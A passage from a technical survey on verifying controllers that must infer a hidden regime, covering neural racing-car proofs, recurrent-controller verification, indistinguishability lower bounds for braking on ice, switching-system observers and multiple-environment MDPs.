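All five segment types ended up with the same pre-region. The car must enter each segment between 0.75 and 0.83 metres from the left wall, heading within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, at exactly 2.4 m/s. The region also extends 0.24 metres along the track, the distance the car travels between two control steps, because the car can cross into a new segment at any moment between them.

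Boxes cannot describe how variables depend on each other. A car slightly left of the middle might be safe only if it points slightly to the right, but a box covering a range of positions and a range of headings includes every combination of the two.

### What the proof cost

Verisig combined the networks with models of the car and the LiDAR, and the tool Flow* enclosed the reachable set. Verisig can only check safety properties, so Ivanov and his co-authors set a deadline by which the car had to be in the post-region.

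The enclosure splits into branches whenever the estimator could output more than one type or a ray could hit more than one wall. To keep the sets small, the researchers cut each turn's pre-region into 5-by-5-millimetre pieces, which gave 1,000 instances per turn. They also verified a simplified version, with only 20 instances per turn, that ignored the uncertainty from sampling the controller at discrete times.

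| Turn | Average branches | Average time, 1,000 instances | Average time, 20 simplified instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 8.2 | 5.8 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 90° left | 6.8 | 7.1 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 120° right | 12.2 | 12.2 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 120° left | 14.6 | 11.4 hours | 2.9 hours |

Some instances had more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. The four turns together needed about 36,500 hours of computing, which would take nearly three weeks on the researchers' 80-core machine if each instance used one core. The simplified version needed 208 hours, so a quarter of a metre of uncertainty about where the controller first acts in a segment multiplied the computing time by about 175. Left and right turns needed separate proofs because the estimator does not treat them symmetrically.

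Bounding the networks took only about 5% of the time. The rest went to the car's motion, the ray geometry and the branches these create, so a faster neural network verifier would hardly have helped.

The study also verified a version of the car that receives its exact state and the true segment type. Verifying the 90-degree right turn then took 24 instances of about four minutes each, less than two hours in total, compared with 5,800 hours for the LiDAR version. The proof also covered a pre-region 30 centimetres wide instead of 8. These differences come from both working from raw scans and inferring the regime, and no experiment in the study separates the two effects.

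Straight segments can have any length above a minimum, so they needed a separate induction. The car may drift slightly outside a region and come back several steps later, which makes it hard to find a region that it never leaves. Ivanov and his co-authors therefore found a set of headings, speeds and positions across the corridor to which the car keeps returning. They proved that the car reaches this set within the shortest permitted straight. They also proved that from there it always returns to the set further along the corridor, staying within the post-region's limits on those quantities in between. Because the scan is the same everywhere along a straight, one verification instance, which took under three minutes, covered every return. Proving that the car reaches the set took another 20 instances of about an hour each.

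### Single networks on the whole track

As an alternative to the bank, the researchers trained single networks on one complete track. They tried three sizes, up to 256 neurons per layer for the LiDAR version, and trained each size five times. None of these networks completed a lap safely, whereas training the separate networks was fast and stable.

This is good evidence that dividing the task makes it easier to learn, but the comparison isn't quite even. The bank came with an estimator that was already trained separately and keeps its last estimate, while a single LiDAR network receives only the current scan. But the networks that received the exact state also failed, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. Ivanov and his co-authors accept that a larger network or a different reward might succeed.

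### From the simulated corridor to a real one

The bank did not pass at the first attempt either, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure three or four times with different rewards before they could verify the result. The repeated attempts make the method more laborious but do not weaken the final proof. Each failure also leaves an engineer unsure whether to change the controller, the regions or the verifier's settings.

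The proof covers a simple model of a car travelling at 2.4 m/s, or about 5 miles per hour. According to *Case Study*, the real vehicle can reach 40 miles per hour. The proof also does not apply if the car enters a segment half a degree off course.

The most important assumption is that every ray returns the exact distance to the nearest wall. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that controllers that earlier work had verified in simulation for the same kind of car had a number of accidents in a real corridor. Metallic surfaces reflected some of the rays, which made gaps appear where there were walls, and covering those surfaces greatly reduced the number of accidents. The 2023 paper models these faulty rays for use in verification. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) relaxes the assumption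 more simply, by adding uniform random noise to each of the 21 distances.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* replaces exact perception with measured error rates. The car moves on a coarse grid, and a network estimates its position from 21 noisy distances. For each grid state and segment type, simulation shows how often the network gives each possible estimate. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which every move has a known probability. The car fails if it hits a wall or takes more than 30 steps to finish a segment.

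To cover tracks in any order, the method looks for a condition φ on the probabilities of the car's possible states. Whenever φ holds at the start of a segment, the car must fail there with probability at most ε, whatever the segment's type, and φ must hold again for the runs that survive. The probability of failing somewhere in k segments is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The condition φ does the same job as the shared pre-region in the 2021 proof.

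For straights alone, ε is 0, so the modelled car never fails. For right turns and straights, ε is 0.13, which allows a failure probability of up to 75% over ten segments. With left turns included, ε is 0.74, and the bound reaches 93% after two segments. These bounds are loose: from a good starting position, the exact worst-case failure probability is 6.9% for four right turns in a row and 33.8% for four left turns. The calculation needs much less computation than the 2021 proof, taking about six minutes on a laptop for all the segment types. But the method allows for noisy perception only by assuming that a perfect estimator gives the controller the true segment type, so it leaves out the problem of inferring the regime.

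The same work also shows why error rates should be measured separately for each regime. In its second example, a network guides an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera, and estimates the aircraft's heading correctly for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. Over two consecutive stretches from a good start, the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline is 3% if both are bright and 55% if both are dark. Pooling the images gives 31%, which is far too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones.

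### Controllers that keep the regime in memory

The racing car's estimator stores one of five labels. A recurrent neural network instead stores a list of numbers, called its hidden state, which it updates at every step. In the braking car, these numbers could carry evidence about the road surface from one step to the next. No part of such a network outputs a label such as "ice", so there is no separate estimator to inspect.

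Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify such controllers by adding the network's hidden state h to the plant's state x. Each step of the closed loop maps a pair (x, h) to the next pair, although the network receives only an observation of x. The plant may have several possible next states, for example because of wind, and a proof has to cover them all. Requirements are temporal-logic formulas about x.

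This framework can express an unobserved regime. Its models combine linear inequalities with "and" and "or", so x could include a flag for the road surface that the network never receives. None of the experiments has such a flag. The networks mostly use memory to infer speed, because they observe positions and angles but not how fast these are changing.

Memory makes approximate bounds deteriorate quickly, as a small network from the paper shows. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 at every step, and it computes

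y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + previous z),

with z starting at 0. Interval bounds put y₁ at no more than 1 and y₂ at no less than 0, so as far as the bounds show, z could rise by 1 at every step. After three steps, they allow z to be as high as 3. But y₁ can never exceed y₂, so the true value of z is 0 forever. The error comes from bounding y₁ and y₂ separately, and the memory adds it again at each step.

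An exact method avoids this by writing all the steps as one optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron at each step to record whether it is on. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Hosseini and colleagues first use the quickly computed bounds to settle as many of these variables as possible, as verifiers of single networks do. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the neuron y₂ is always on and needs no variable.

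They tested the combination on a simulated lunar lander controlled by two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, checking whether its tilt stays within a limit after a given number of steps. An older method, which unrolls the recurrent network into one long ordinary network, needed more than two hours for five steps and ran out of time at six. For ten steps, which is only a small part of a landing, the exact method without the quick bounds took 23 to 37 minutes, and the combined method took 7 to 9. The quick bounds alone were enough for the first two steps but rarely after that.

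### Requirements without a time limit

Hosseini and his co-authors prove that no algorithm can decide every requirement with an unlimited horizon for these systems, so they use partial methods, each suited to particular kinds of requirement.

One way to prove that a requirement always holds is to find an invariant. The search can start from the initial states and add the states reached at each step until a step adds nothing new. It can also start from every conceivable state and follow them all forwards. If they all satisfy the requirement after a few steps, it holds from then on, and the method only has to check those first few steps from the real starting states.

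They applied these searches to a cart that balances a pole, starting from the centre with the pole upright. The controller always had to keep the pole's angle below a limit and the cart near the centre. A controller with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons passed at all four limits, from 4.5 to 18 degrees, in under 12 seconds each. One with a single layer of 16 failed at all four within 3 seconds. For a single layer of 32, the tool proved the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on the 6-degree and 18-degree limits, even though the 4.5-degree proof implies both.

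We can prove that an event eventually happens by showing that every run reaches it within some fixed number of steps. To refute the claim, Hosseini and colleagues search for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier pair (x, h) without the event having happened and so could repeat the same loop forever. Both the plant state x and the memory h have to match, because the controller may act differently in the same plant state if its memory is different.

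As printed, however, the lasso algorithm can report loops that don't exist. It reports a loop whenever a state reachable at one step was also reachable at an earlier step, but two different runs may have reached that state. Take a counter that starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and rises by 1 at each step. The value 1 is possible both at the start and after one step, so the algorithm would report that the counter might never reach 5, although it always does. A correct search must check that a single run returns to one of its own earlier states. Unless the software adds this condition, its reports that something may never happen are unreliable when the system has more than one starting state.

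This affects their pendulum experiment, in which the starting position is uncertain and the controller must eventually swing the pendulum upright. The searches also took much longer as the controller's recurrent memory grew. With one recurrent layer of 10 neurons, they took at most about three minutes. With 20 neurons, they took between 36 minutes and nearly two hours, and with two layers of 10, three of the four exceeded the 10,000-second limit.

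These recurrent networks are tiny compared with the racing car's, and their failed proofs are harder to use. If a branch of the racing-car proof ends with the car hitting a wall, the engineer can see which segment type the estimator had predicted and retrain that component. A failed proof for a recurrent controller produces at best a list of hidden values that doesn't show which regime the network had inferred.

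### Letting a language model propose the regimes

In all of this work, people chose the regimes. In *LEMCA* (Krishna, Pacelli and Jayaraman, 2026), a language model chooses them by writing a short program that lists the controller's modes, the sensor settings for each and the rules for switching between them. The aim is to save energy and computation by using good sensors only when the task requires them.

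Training has three stages for most of the tasks. First, reinforcement learning trains a controller for each mode, while the program's rules switch modes using the true state of the simulation. Next, a monitor for each mode learns to reproduce those switches from the sensor readings available in that mode. Finally, the controllers train again with the monitors triggering the switches, which lets them adapt to switches that come early or late. The language model receives the resulting cost and performance and edits the better programs, and the cycle repeats.

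In most settings, the designs cost at least 20% less to run than comparable controllers with one fixed sensor setting. For a robot moving among obstacles, they cost about a tenth as much. The language model often divided tasks at natural points. For example, when the task was to swing up a pole and balance it, the model chose a precise sensor for the swing and a noisier one for balancing.

These results are averages over simulated runs, and LEMCA contains no safety proof. The search accepts any design whose average performance is high enough, so a design can pass even if it occasionally fails badly. In the obstacle task, the robot only had to succeed in 80% of runs.

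A design from LEMCA could still be a starting point for a proof, because it has a short list of modes and readable rules for switching between them. But where a learned monitor makes the switches, verifying the rules would not be enough, because the monitor only imitates them. An engineer would have to find pre- and post-regions and verify the monitors and controllers together, as in the racing-car study. Some designs would also need extra guarantees. In a task where a cup has to catch a ball on a string, the language model's design turns off all the sensors after the catch. The monitor then can't detect whether the ball has fallen out, so the engineer would have to prove that the ball will stay in the cup.

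## When two regimes produce the same observations

Ivanov and colleagues' racing car cannot at first distinguish a right turn from a straight, but this is harmless because it should keep to the middle of the corridor in both. Ambiguity is harder to handle for the braking car, because a dry road and an icy one can require different commands.

### Why the controller acts alike in both regimes

Two regimes are indistinguishable if they can produce the same observations under the same actions. Here, a controller is any rule that chooses the next action from the observations and actions so far. It can be a network with unlimited memory and can contain a learned regime estimator.

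Suppose the system runs once in each regime, with starting states and disturbances for which the observations match as long as the actions do. The first observation is the same in both runs, so the controller takes the same first action. That action leads to the same second observation, so the controller again has the same record in both runs and takes the same action. By induction, its actions are the same at every step.

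A controller can therefore meet both specifications only if a single strategy satisfies both. If such a strategy exists, the controller can follow it without knowing the regime. Otherwise, a larger network or more training cannot help, because the argument does not depend on how the controller chooses its actions. Random choices do not help either, because if the runs in the two regimes use the same random numbers, they still take the same actions, and at least one of them fails.

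At any one moment, the command must therefore be acceptable in every regime that the observations have not ruled out (the shared-action condition). For the braking requirements at speed v and distance d, such a command exists only if v² ≤ 4d.

A controller that meets the condition now may be unable to meet it later. Suppose the dry-road requirement is only that the car stops before the obstacle, and the car is 30 metres away at 10 m/s. Coasting for one second is safe on a dry road, where full braking stops the car in 6.25 metres, and it satisfies u ≤ 2 on ice. The car is then 20 metres from the obstacle and can still satisfy either requirement, but no single braking plan satisfies both. A guarantee therefore needs one strategy that works in both regimes for the whole run, and finding it is a separate search problem.

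### The braking car with no sign of ice

Assume that the sensors measure only d and v, and that the brakes deliver the commanded deceleration whenever the tyres can. Up to 2 m/s², the tyres can deliver it on either surface, so the car slows in the same way on both. To tell the surfaces apart, the controller would have to command a harder deceleration, which is allowed on a dry road but forbidden by the ice clause.

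The controller therefore has to keep u at or below 2 throughout, and from 10 m/s the car needs 10²/(2·2) = 25 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 20 metres away, no controller meets both requirements, because even with constant braking at 2 the car reaches the obstacle after 2.8 seconds at 4.5 m/s. The engineer has to add a sensor, limit the speed at that distance to 8.9 m/s, or weaken one of the requirements.

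### How long the car can go without knowing

Suppose the car also has a wheel-slip sensor. Even gentle braking makes the wheels slip slightly more on ice, so the controller can identify the surface after T seconds of braking. Until then it brakes at 2, the hardest braking acceptable on both surfaces. Once it has identified the road as dry, it brakes at 8.

In the first T seconds, the car covers 10T − T² metres and slows to 10 − 2T m/s. Stopping from that speed at 8 m/s² takes another (10 − 2T)²/16 metres. The total stopping distance is

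6.25 + 7.5T − 0.75T².

For an obstacle 20 metres away, this is short enough only if T ≤ (7.5 − √15)/1.5, or about 2.4 seconds. No controller can stop the car in time with a longer delay, since braking less at the start would leave the car closer to the obstacle and moving faster. With a delay of 2.5 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at 2.2 m/s.

| Distance to obstacle at 10 m/s | Longest tolerable delay |
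|---|---|
| 25 m | no limit, because braking at 2 is enough |
| 20 m | 2.42 s |
| 15 m | 1.35 s |
| 10 m | 0.53 s |
| 6.25 m | none |

A proof for this car needs a bound on the identification delay, not a perfect classifier. If the car is on a dry road, 20 metres from the obstacle, the estimator can output "ice" for the first 2.4 seconds without causing a crash. But a single output of "dry" on ice makes the controller brake at 8 and violate the ice clause. The estimator has to meet two conditions, neither of which follows from 99% accuracy on test data: it must never output "dry" on ice, and on a dry road it must always output "dry" within 2.4 seconds of the start of braking.

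The road also has to stay dry until the car stops. After braking at 2 m/s² for 2.4 seconds, the car is still travelling at 5.2 m/s and needs another 0.65 seconds of full braking to stop. The proof therefore has to assume a dwell time of at least 3.05 seconds, measured from when the car starts to brake.

### Noisy readings

With noisy sensors, both regimes may be able to produce any record of observations, but with different probabilities. Let P₀ and P₁ be the probability distributions of the record in regimes 0 and 1. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest value of |P₀(A) − P₁(A)| over all sets A of records. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if the record always reveals the regime.

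If every decision that succeeds in one regime fails in the other, then the controller fails with probability at least (1 − TV)/2 in at least one of the regimes, where TV is the total variation distance between the two regimes' observation distributions.

To prove this, let A be the set of records after which the controller makes a decision that succeeds in regime 0. In regime 0, it fails with probability 1 − P₀(A). In regime 1, all of those decisions fail, so the failure probability is at least P₁(A). The two failure probabilities add up to at least

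1 − P₀(A) + P₁(A) ≥ 1 − TV,

and the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. If the controller makes random choices, we can include its random numbers in the record. They have the same distribution in both regimes, so TV does not change.

Statisticians call this Le Cam's two-point method. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives it similarly, by converting a decision into a test between two hypotheses. The bound does not apply if a single decision succeeds in both regimes, as braking at 1.5 does when the obstacle is 40 metres away.

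Suppose, for example, that each wheel-slip reading has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0 on a dry road and 1 on ice. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. For one reading, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 2Φ(½) − 1 = 0.38, so the failure probability in the worse regime is at least 0.31. For n independent readings, the average contains all the information about the surface, and the lower bound becomes Φ(−√n/2).

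| Independent readings | Least possible failure probability in the worse regime |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.023 |
| 36 | 0.0013 |
| 91 | about one in a million |

These limits are exact, because a controller attains them by deciding "ice" whenever the average exceeds ½.

At ten readings a second, the car that starts 20 metres from the obstacle gets 24 readings before its 2.4 seconds run out. By then it must have braked harder than 2 if the road is dry, but it must never do so on ice, so the two decisions are incompatible. The bound is 0.7%. Reducing it to one in a million would require about 38 independent readings a second.

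Real sensor errors often persist from one reading to the next. If every pair of readings has a correlation of 0.1, the failure probability in the worse regime is at least 5.7%, however many readings the controller takes. If all the readings share the same error, taking sixteen is no better than taking one.

TV can be hard to calculate for complicated sensors. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, bounds it using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how strongly, on average, the data favour the true distribution over the other. TV is at most the square root of this divergence, by a weak form of Pinsker's inequality. In the wheel-slip example, the divergence for n readings is n/2. The resulting failure bound is 0.15 for one reading, about half the true value, and useless for two or more.

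The notes also extend to more than two regimes. If each of M regimes needs a different decision, then by Fano's inequality the failure probability in the worst regime is at least 1 − (K + ln 2)/ln M, where K is the average KL divergence over all ordered pairs of regimes. With 16 regimes and K = 0.2, the bound is 0.68. A two-regime bound cannot exceed 0.5, because a random guess between two options is right half the time.

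The controller does not affect the readings in these statistical examples, but in a closed loop its actions influence what it observes. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the distribution of the data depend on both the unknown system and the algorithm that acts on it. The two-point proof still works for any fixed controller, but the total variation distance it uses depends on that controller.

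Suppose the mean wheel-slip reading on ice is u/2, where u is the braking level. A car that coasts (u = 0) gets no information about the surface, and a car that brakes at u = 1 needs four times as many readings as one that brakes at u = 2 for the same failure probability. To find a limit that applies to every controller, we need the largest total variation distance (TV) between the two regimes' observations that any permitted strategy can produce.

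Chen and colleagues develop general lower bounds for problems of this kind, which combine the difficulty of exploring with that of estimating. For bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses an option and observes a noisy reward, their results determine which classes can be learned in finite time. The upper and lower limits on that time can still differ exponentially, so an engineer cannot expect the theory to give a usable deadline for a particular car.

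### Tests for linear systems

For linear systems, control theory has exact tests for whether a controller can recover the regime. Suppose that in regime q the system obeys ẋ = A_q x + B_q u and the sensors measure y = C_q x. De Santis, Di Benedetto and Pola (2008), in *Observability and Detectability of Linear Switching Systems*, call a system location observable if, for some suitable input, the measurements determine the current regime after a finite time. They prove that this is possible exactly when, for every pair of regimes i and h,

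C_i A_iᵏ B_i ≠ C_h A_hᵏ B_h for some k,

where k runs from 0 up to one less than the number of state variables in the two regimes together.

The products C Aᵏ B determine how the output responds to an input when the system starts at rest. If all these products match across the two regimes, both regimes give the same output for every input when they start at rest, so no controller can distinguish them. De Santis and colleagues use this argument to prove that the condition is necessary.

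Here is a small indistinguishable pair, again with semicolons between the rows of each matrix:

A = [−1, 0; 0, −1] and C = [1, 0] in both regimes, B₁ = [1; 1], B₂ = [1; −1].

Only x₁ is measured, and it obeys ẋ₁ = −x₁ + u in both regimes. The products C Aᵏ B are therefore (−1)ᵏ in both. The input raises x₂ in regime 1 and lowers it in regime 2. From rest and under the same input, x₂ in regime 2 is the negative of x₂ in regime 1. If x₂ must be at least 0.5 after five seconds in both regimes, any controller that succeeds in one regime fails in the other.

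A second sensor that measures x₂ makes the system location observable when the input is non-zero, because the input moves that reading in opposite directions in the two regimes. If u stays at 0, x₂ decays the same way in both regimes, and the readings can remain identical.

The definition requires only that at least one input reveal the regime, because a linear system at rest with no input gives a reading of zero in every regime. No linear system could pass a test that required identification under every input. De Santis and colleagues show that if the condition holds, almost every input reveals the regime. The exceptions include feedback that keeps the system at rest, so a controller that holds its target perfectly may get no evidence about the regime until a disturbance arrives.

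Lou (2011), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Distinguishability of Linear Control Systems*, uses a stricter definition. Two systems are distinguishable if their outputs differ for every combination of starting states and input, except when all of these are zero. For systems without a direct path from input to output, the test is whether the matrix

[C₁, −C₂, 0; A₁ − λI, 0, B₁; 0, A₂ − λI, B₂]

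has full column rank for every complex number λ. The pair above fails even with both variables measured. At λ = −1, the matrix has five columns but only rank 3, which reflects the fact that the two regimes coast identically.

The systems ẋ = −x + u and ẋ = −2x + u, with x measured, pass the test. If their outputs y were always the same, then −y + u would equal −2y + u, so y and u would both be 0. The output therefore distinguishes the regimes unless y and u are always 0. Counting rows and columns also shows that no pair can pass if the system has fewer measured quantities than inputs.

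With exact, continuous measurements, the identification delay can be arbitrarily short. Lou notes that distinguishability does not depend on how long the observation lasts, and the reconstruction by De Santis and colleagues uses derivatives of the output at a single moment. Differentiating a real signal amplifies its noise, so in practice a controller has to collect readings over time.

For sampled systems, the main condition in *Data-driven distributionally robust control of partially observable jump linear systems* (2021) is that two different sequences of regimes, from any pair of starting states, must give different outputs over a window of N steps for almost every sequence of inputs. At ten steps a second, a 20-step window would take about two seconds, so a regime that lasts less than that may end before the controller has identified it.

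### Probing actions

A controller can choose its actions partly to find out which regime is active. *Optimal Input Design for Affine Model Discrimination with Applications in Intention-Aware Vehicles* (2017) looks for the separating input that minimizes an objective function. An input is separating if every possible observed run fits only one model, whatever the values of the noise and other uncertain quantities. The time at which the models separate may depend on the noise, which an earlier, more conservative formulation did not allow.

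The wheel-slip sensor from earlier still has a mean reading of 0 on a dry road and u/2 on ice, but each error is now at most 0.3 in either direction. Dry readings therefore lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and icy ones between u/2 − 0.3 and u/2 + 0.3. These ranges do not overlap when u exceeds 1.2, so a single reading while braking at u = 2 identifies the surface.

If the errors can reach 0.6, the ranges are disjoint only when u exceeds 2.4, which the ice clause forbids. At u = 2, a constant reading of 0.5 fits both surfaces, however long it continues. Averaging the readings does not help if the proof must cover every error sequence within the limit. A probing action must satisfy the requirements of every regime that is still possible, so the safest actions are sometimes useless for identifying the regime.

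*ZETA* (2025), a software library, automates the design of these inputs for linear models. It encloses the outputs that each model can produce and searches for an input sequence that separates the enclosures. The length of the sequence is the proven bound on the identification delay that the braking proof needs. The sequence is fixed in advance, so an engineer also has to check that it is safe under every model.

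*Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) instead updates the input as measurements arrive. It gives more weight to the regimes that fit the data worst, to eliminate them quickly.

### Observers that eliminate regimes

An observer is an algorithm that estimates a system's hidden state from its measurements. A set-valued observer returns every state consistent with the measurements and the stated error limits. Khajenejad and Yong (2021), in *Simultaneous Mode, State and Input Set-Valued Observers for Switched Nonlinear Systems*, run one such observer per regime. Each observer computes a residual, the difference between the measurements and what its regime predicts. If the residual exceeds the largest value possible under that regime, their method eliminates the regime.

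As long as the models and error limits are correct, this never eliminates the true regime, because the true regime's residual cannot exceed the threshold. That guarantee is valuable for a controller that filters its commands using the regimes that are still possible. It corresponds to the first condition in the braking car example, that the car never rules out ice when the road is icy.

The car's other condition, a deadline for ruling out ice on a dry road, is harder to meet. Calculating the smallest valid threshold is NP-hard, so Khajenejad and Yong use the smaller of two overestimates. One requires checking every corner of a high-dimensional box, which has about 9 × 10¹⁵ corners after ten steps with two state variables and one sensor. The other is easy to calculate but usually looser in the early steps, when ruling out ice matters most for braking. A loose threshold is safe, but it leaves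 false regimes in the set for longer.

Khajenejad and Yong also give two sets of conditions meant to guarantee that the algorithm eventually eliminates every false regime, but neither is sufficient as printed. One compares the thresholds with an assumed limit on the size of the state, and it becomes easier to satisfy as that limit grows. Two identical copies of one regime can satisfy it, although no observer could tell them apart.

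The other set requires the unknown disturbance to have unlimited total energy. Suppose two sensors measure the same stable quantity, each with noise of up to 1, and an attacker adds a constant 0.001 to one of them. This offset has unlimited energy over an infinite run, but the readings are consistent with an attack on either sensor, so a method that never eliminates a regime that could be true has to keep both regimes.

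Even correct conditions of this kind would not be enough for the braking proof, because they guarantee elimination only after an unspecified number of steps. The analysis also assumes that the regime never changes.

Several observers published in 2026 require the regime to be known already. In *A Mode-wise Adaptive Observer for Autonomous Switched Nonlinear Systems*, Sereno and Hernandez-Vargas (2026) estimate the state and the unknown parameters of each regime. They assign each regime an observer that pauses when the regime ends and resumes when it returns. The parameter error shrinks if the system stays in each regime long enough and the measurements vary enough during that time. Their practical example is HIV treatment, where the regime is the current therapy, which doctors know. On a road, such an observer could estimate how slippery the ice is, but only if something else had already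 determined that the road was icy.

*On Dimension-Varying Control Systems* (2026) covers nonlinear systems whose number of state variables changes between regimes. Its observability result assumes the switches are known and explicitly leaves out the problem of distinguishing the regimes. *Switching Observers for Linear Systems* (2026) switches between two sensor channels at set times to recover the state of a linear system, and cites earlier observers that estimate both the state and the switching signal.

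For a nonlinear car on an unknown surface, the engineer can still enclose the possible sensor readings under each regime, using the same reachability tools that enclose the car's motion. If the enclosures for dry road and ice are disjoint after 2.4 seconds of braking at 2 m/s², that proves the required bound on the delay. If they overlap, the regimes may be indistinguishable or the enclosures may be too loose.

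## Guaranteeing one policy in every possible environment

An engineer can require a controller to succeed with high probability in every regime, even if noisy sensors never reveal which one is active. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) introduced a model for this problem. Its example is a treatment guideline for two populations of patients who respond differently, when doctors cannot tell which population a patient belongs to. The treatment can change as the patient responds, but the guideline has to work well for both populations.

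A Markov decision process (MDP) has finite sets of states and actions, and it gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A multiple-environment MDP is a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions but different probabilities. Each MDP, or environment, represents one regime, and the same environment stays active for the whole run. The controller, or policy, observes the current state but not which environment is active. The question is whether a single policy can meet the objective in every environment.

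An engineer could model the braking car by dividing its distances and speeds into a finite grid and allowing a few levels of braking. "Dry" and "ice" are then two environments on the same grid. If the policy uses a wheel-slip reading, the state must include it.

### Checking a policy that already exists

Suppose the system has n states, the policy has m memory states (such as a count of high wheel-slip readings), and there are k environments. Running the policy in one environment produces a Markov chain whose states are pairs of a system state and a memory state, so it has at most n·m states. The engineer builds k chains, one per environment, and checks each against its environment's specification.

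If the specification is to reach a target, let p(s) be the probability of reaching it from chain state s. This is 1 at the target and 0 wherever the target is out of reach. Everywhere else,

p(s) = Σ P(s, s′)·p(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all next states s′. These are linear equations with at most n·m unknowns, so a computer can solve them in polynomial time. Adding a regime only adds one more set of equations.

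The check is valid whether or not the policy can distinguish the environments. The engineer knows which chain belongs to which environment, and if the policy misidentifies the environment, p is lower in the chains where that error does harm.

Finding a policy is much harder, because until the evidence separates the environments, each choice of action affects all k chains at once.

### A missing card and a duplicate card

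*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) uses two card games to explain what a policy can guarantee. In one game, someone secretly removes a card from a deck. At each step the player can look at the top card and shuffle it back in, or end the game by naming the missing card. There is one environment for each card that could be missing.

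If the deck had three cards, two remain, and each comes up with probability ½. The player knows the missing card once both have appeared. The chance that n draws have all shown the same card, so that the player still doesn't know, is

2·(½)ⁿ = 2^(1−n).

The probability that every draw has shown the same card is ½ after two draws and about 0.2% after ten. Suppose the player keeps drawing until both cards have appeared and then names the third. Let p be the probability of winning once the player has seen one card. The next draw shows the same card again with probability ½, and otherwise it shows the other card and the player wins, so p = ½p + ½ and p = 1. The equation is the same in all three environments.

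Success with probability 1 in every environment is called almost-sure success. Sure success is stronger because it requires that no losing run exists. The missing-card player cannot achieve sure success, since the same card could come up forever, although the probability of that is 0.

In the other game, someone adds a copy of one card, and the player has to name the duplicate. If the deck had three different cards, the duplicated one comes up with probability ½ and the others with probability ¼ each. Any finite sequence of draws is possible whichever card is the duplicate, so every guess has some chance of being wrong. But the player can make that chance as small as they like by drawing enough times and naming the most frequent card. This is called limit-sure success, which means that for every ε > 0, some policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε in every environment.

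*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) uses a simpler deck with three cards of two types. The player has to name the type with two copies, which comes up with probability 2/3 on each draw. If the player names the more frequent type after N draws, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the error probability to e^(−N/18). This bound falls below 1% after 83 draws, but an exact calculation shows that 47 are enough to keep the error below 1%.

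The number of draws needed grows quickly as the environments become more alike. If the more common type came up with probability 0.51 instead of 2/3, the same bound would require about 23,000 draws. Limit-sure success is therefore useful only if the policy can wait for enough draws, and the braking car often has to act sooner.

### Proof and evidence about the environment

Chatterjee and colleagues call a transition revealing if it is possible in some environments but not in others. In the missing-card game, drawing card 2 is revealing because it proves that card 2 is not missing. In the duplicate-card game, every draw is possible in every environment, so no draw is revealing and only how often each card is drawn distinguishes the environments.

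Almost-sure success depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. An engineer with poor probability estimates can still rely on an almost-sure result if the model lists the possible transitions correctly. But such a result can be fragile. If a wheel-slip sensor has even a one-in-a-billion chance of reading "ice" on a dry road, that reading no longer proves that the road is icy.

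A policy can sometimes succeed almost surely without identifying the environment first. Suppose that in environment 1, action a reaches the target with probability ½ and otherwise leaves the state unchanged, while action b has no effect. In environment 2, the effects of a and b are swapped. A policy that alternates between a and b reaches the target with probability 1 in both environments.

Chatterjee and colleagues generalise this idea. Their algorithm first checks, for each revealing transition, whether the policy could still succeed with the environments that remain. It then looks for a set of states that the policy can stay within whichever environment is active, and from which it can succeed in each environment separately. Inside that set, the policy can follow a plan for environment 1 for a while, then a plan for environment 2, and so on until one works.

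A policy can also use repeated failure to identify its environment. If an action would eventually work in one environment and is harmless in the other, the policy can try it many times and, if it keeps failing, switch to a plan for the other environment. The chance that this switch is wrong shrinks with every attempt but never reaches zero, so success is only limit-sure.

### How hard it is to find a policy

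Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, proved that deciding whether some policy almost surely reaches a target in every environment is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can decide this using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the model, but its running time may grow exponentially. Chatterjee and colleagues proved the same for limit-sure success.

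The number of environments causes the difficulty. Any subset of them may still be possible given the evidence so far, and an algorithm may have to analyse each subset. The number of non-empty subsets grows from 31 for five environments to more than a billion for thirty. Both problems take polynomial time when the number of environments is fixed.

Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that the problem is hard by turning a logical formula into a multiple-environment MDP. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause becomes an environment. The policy sets some of the variables, and the rest get random values. A run succeeds in an environment if that environment's clause is true. To succeed in every environment, the policy has to make all the clauses true, whatever the random values are.

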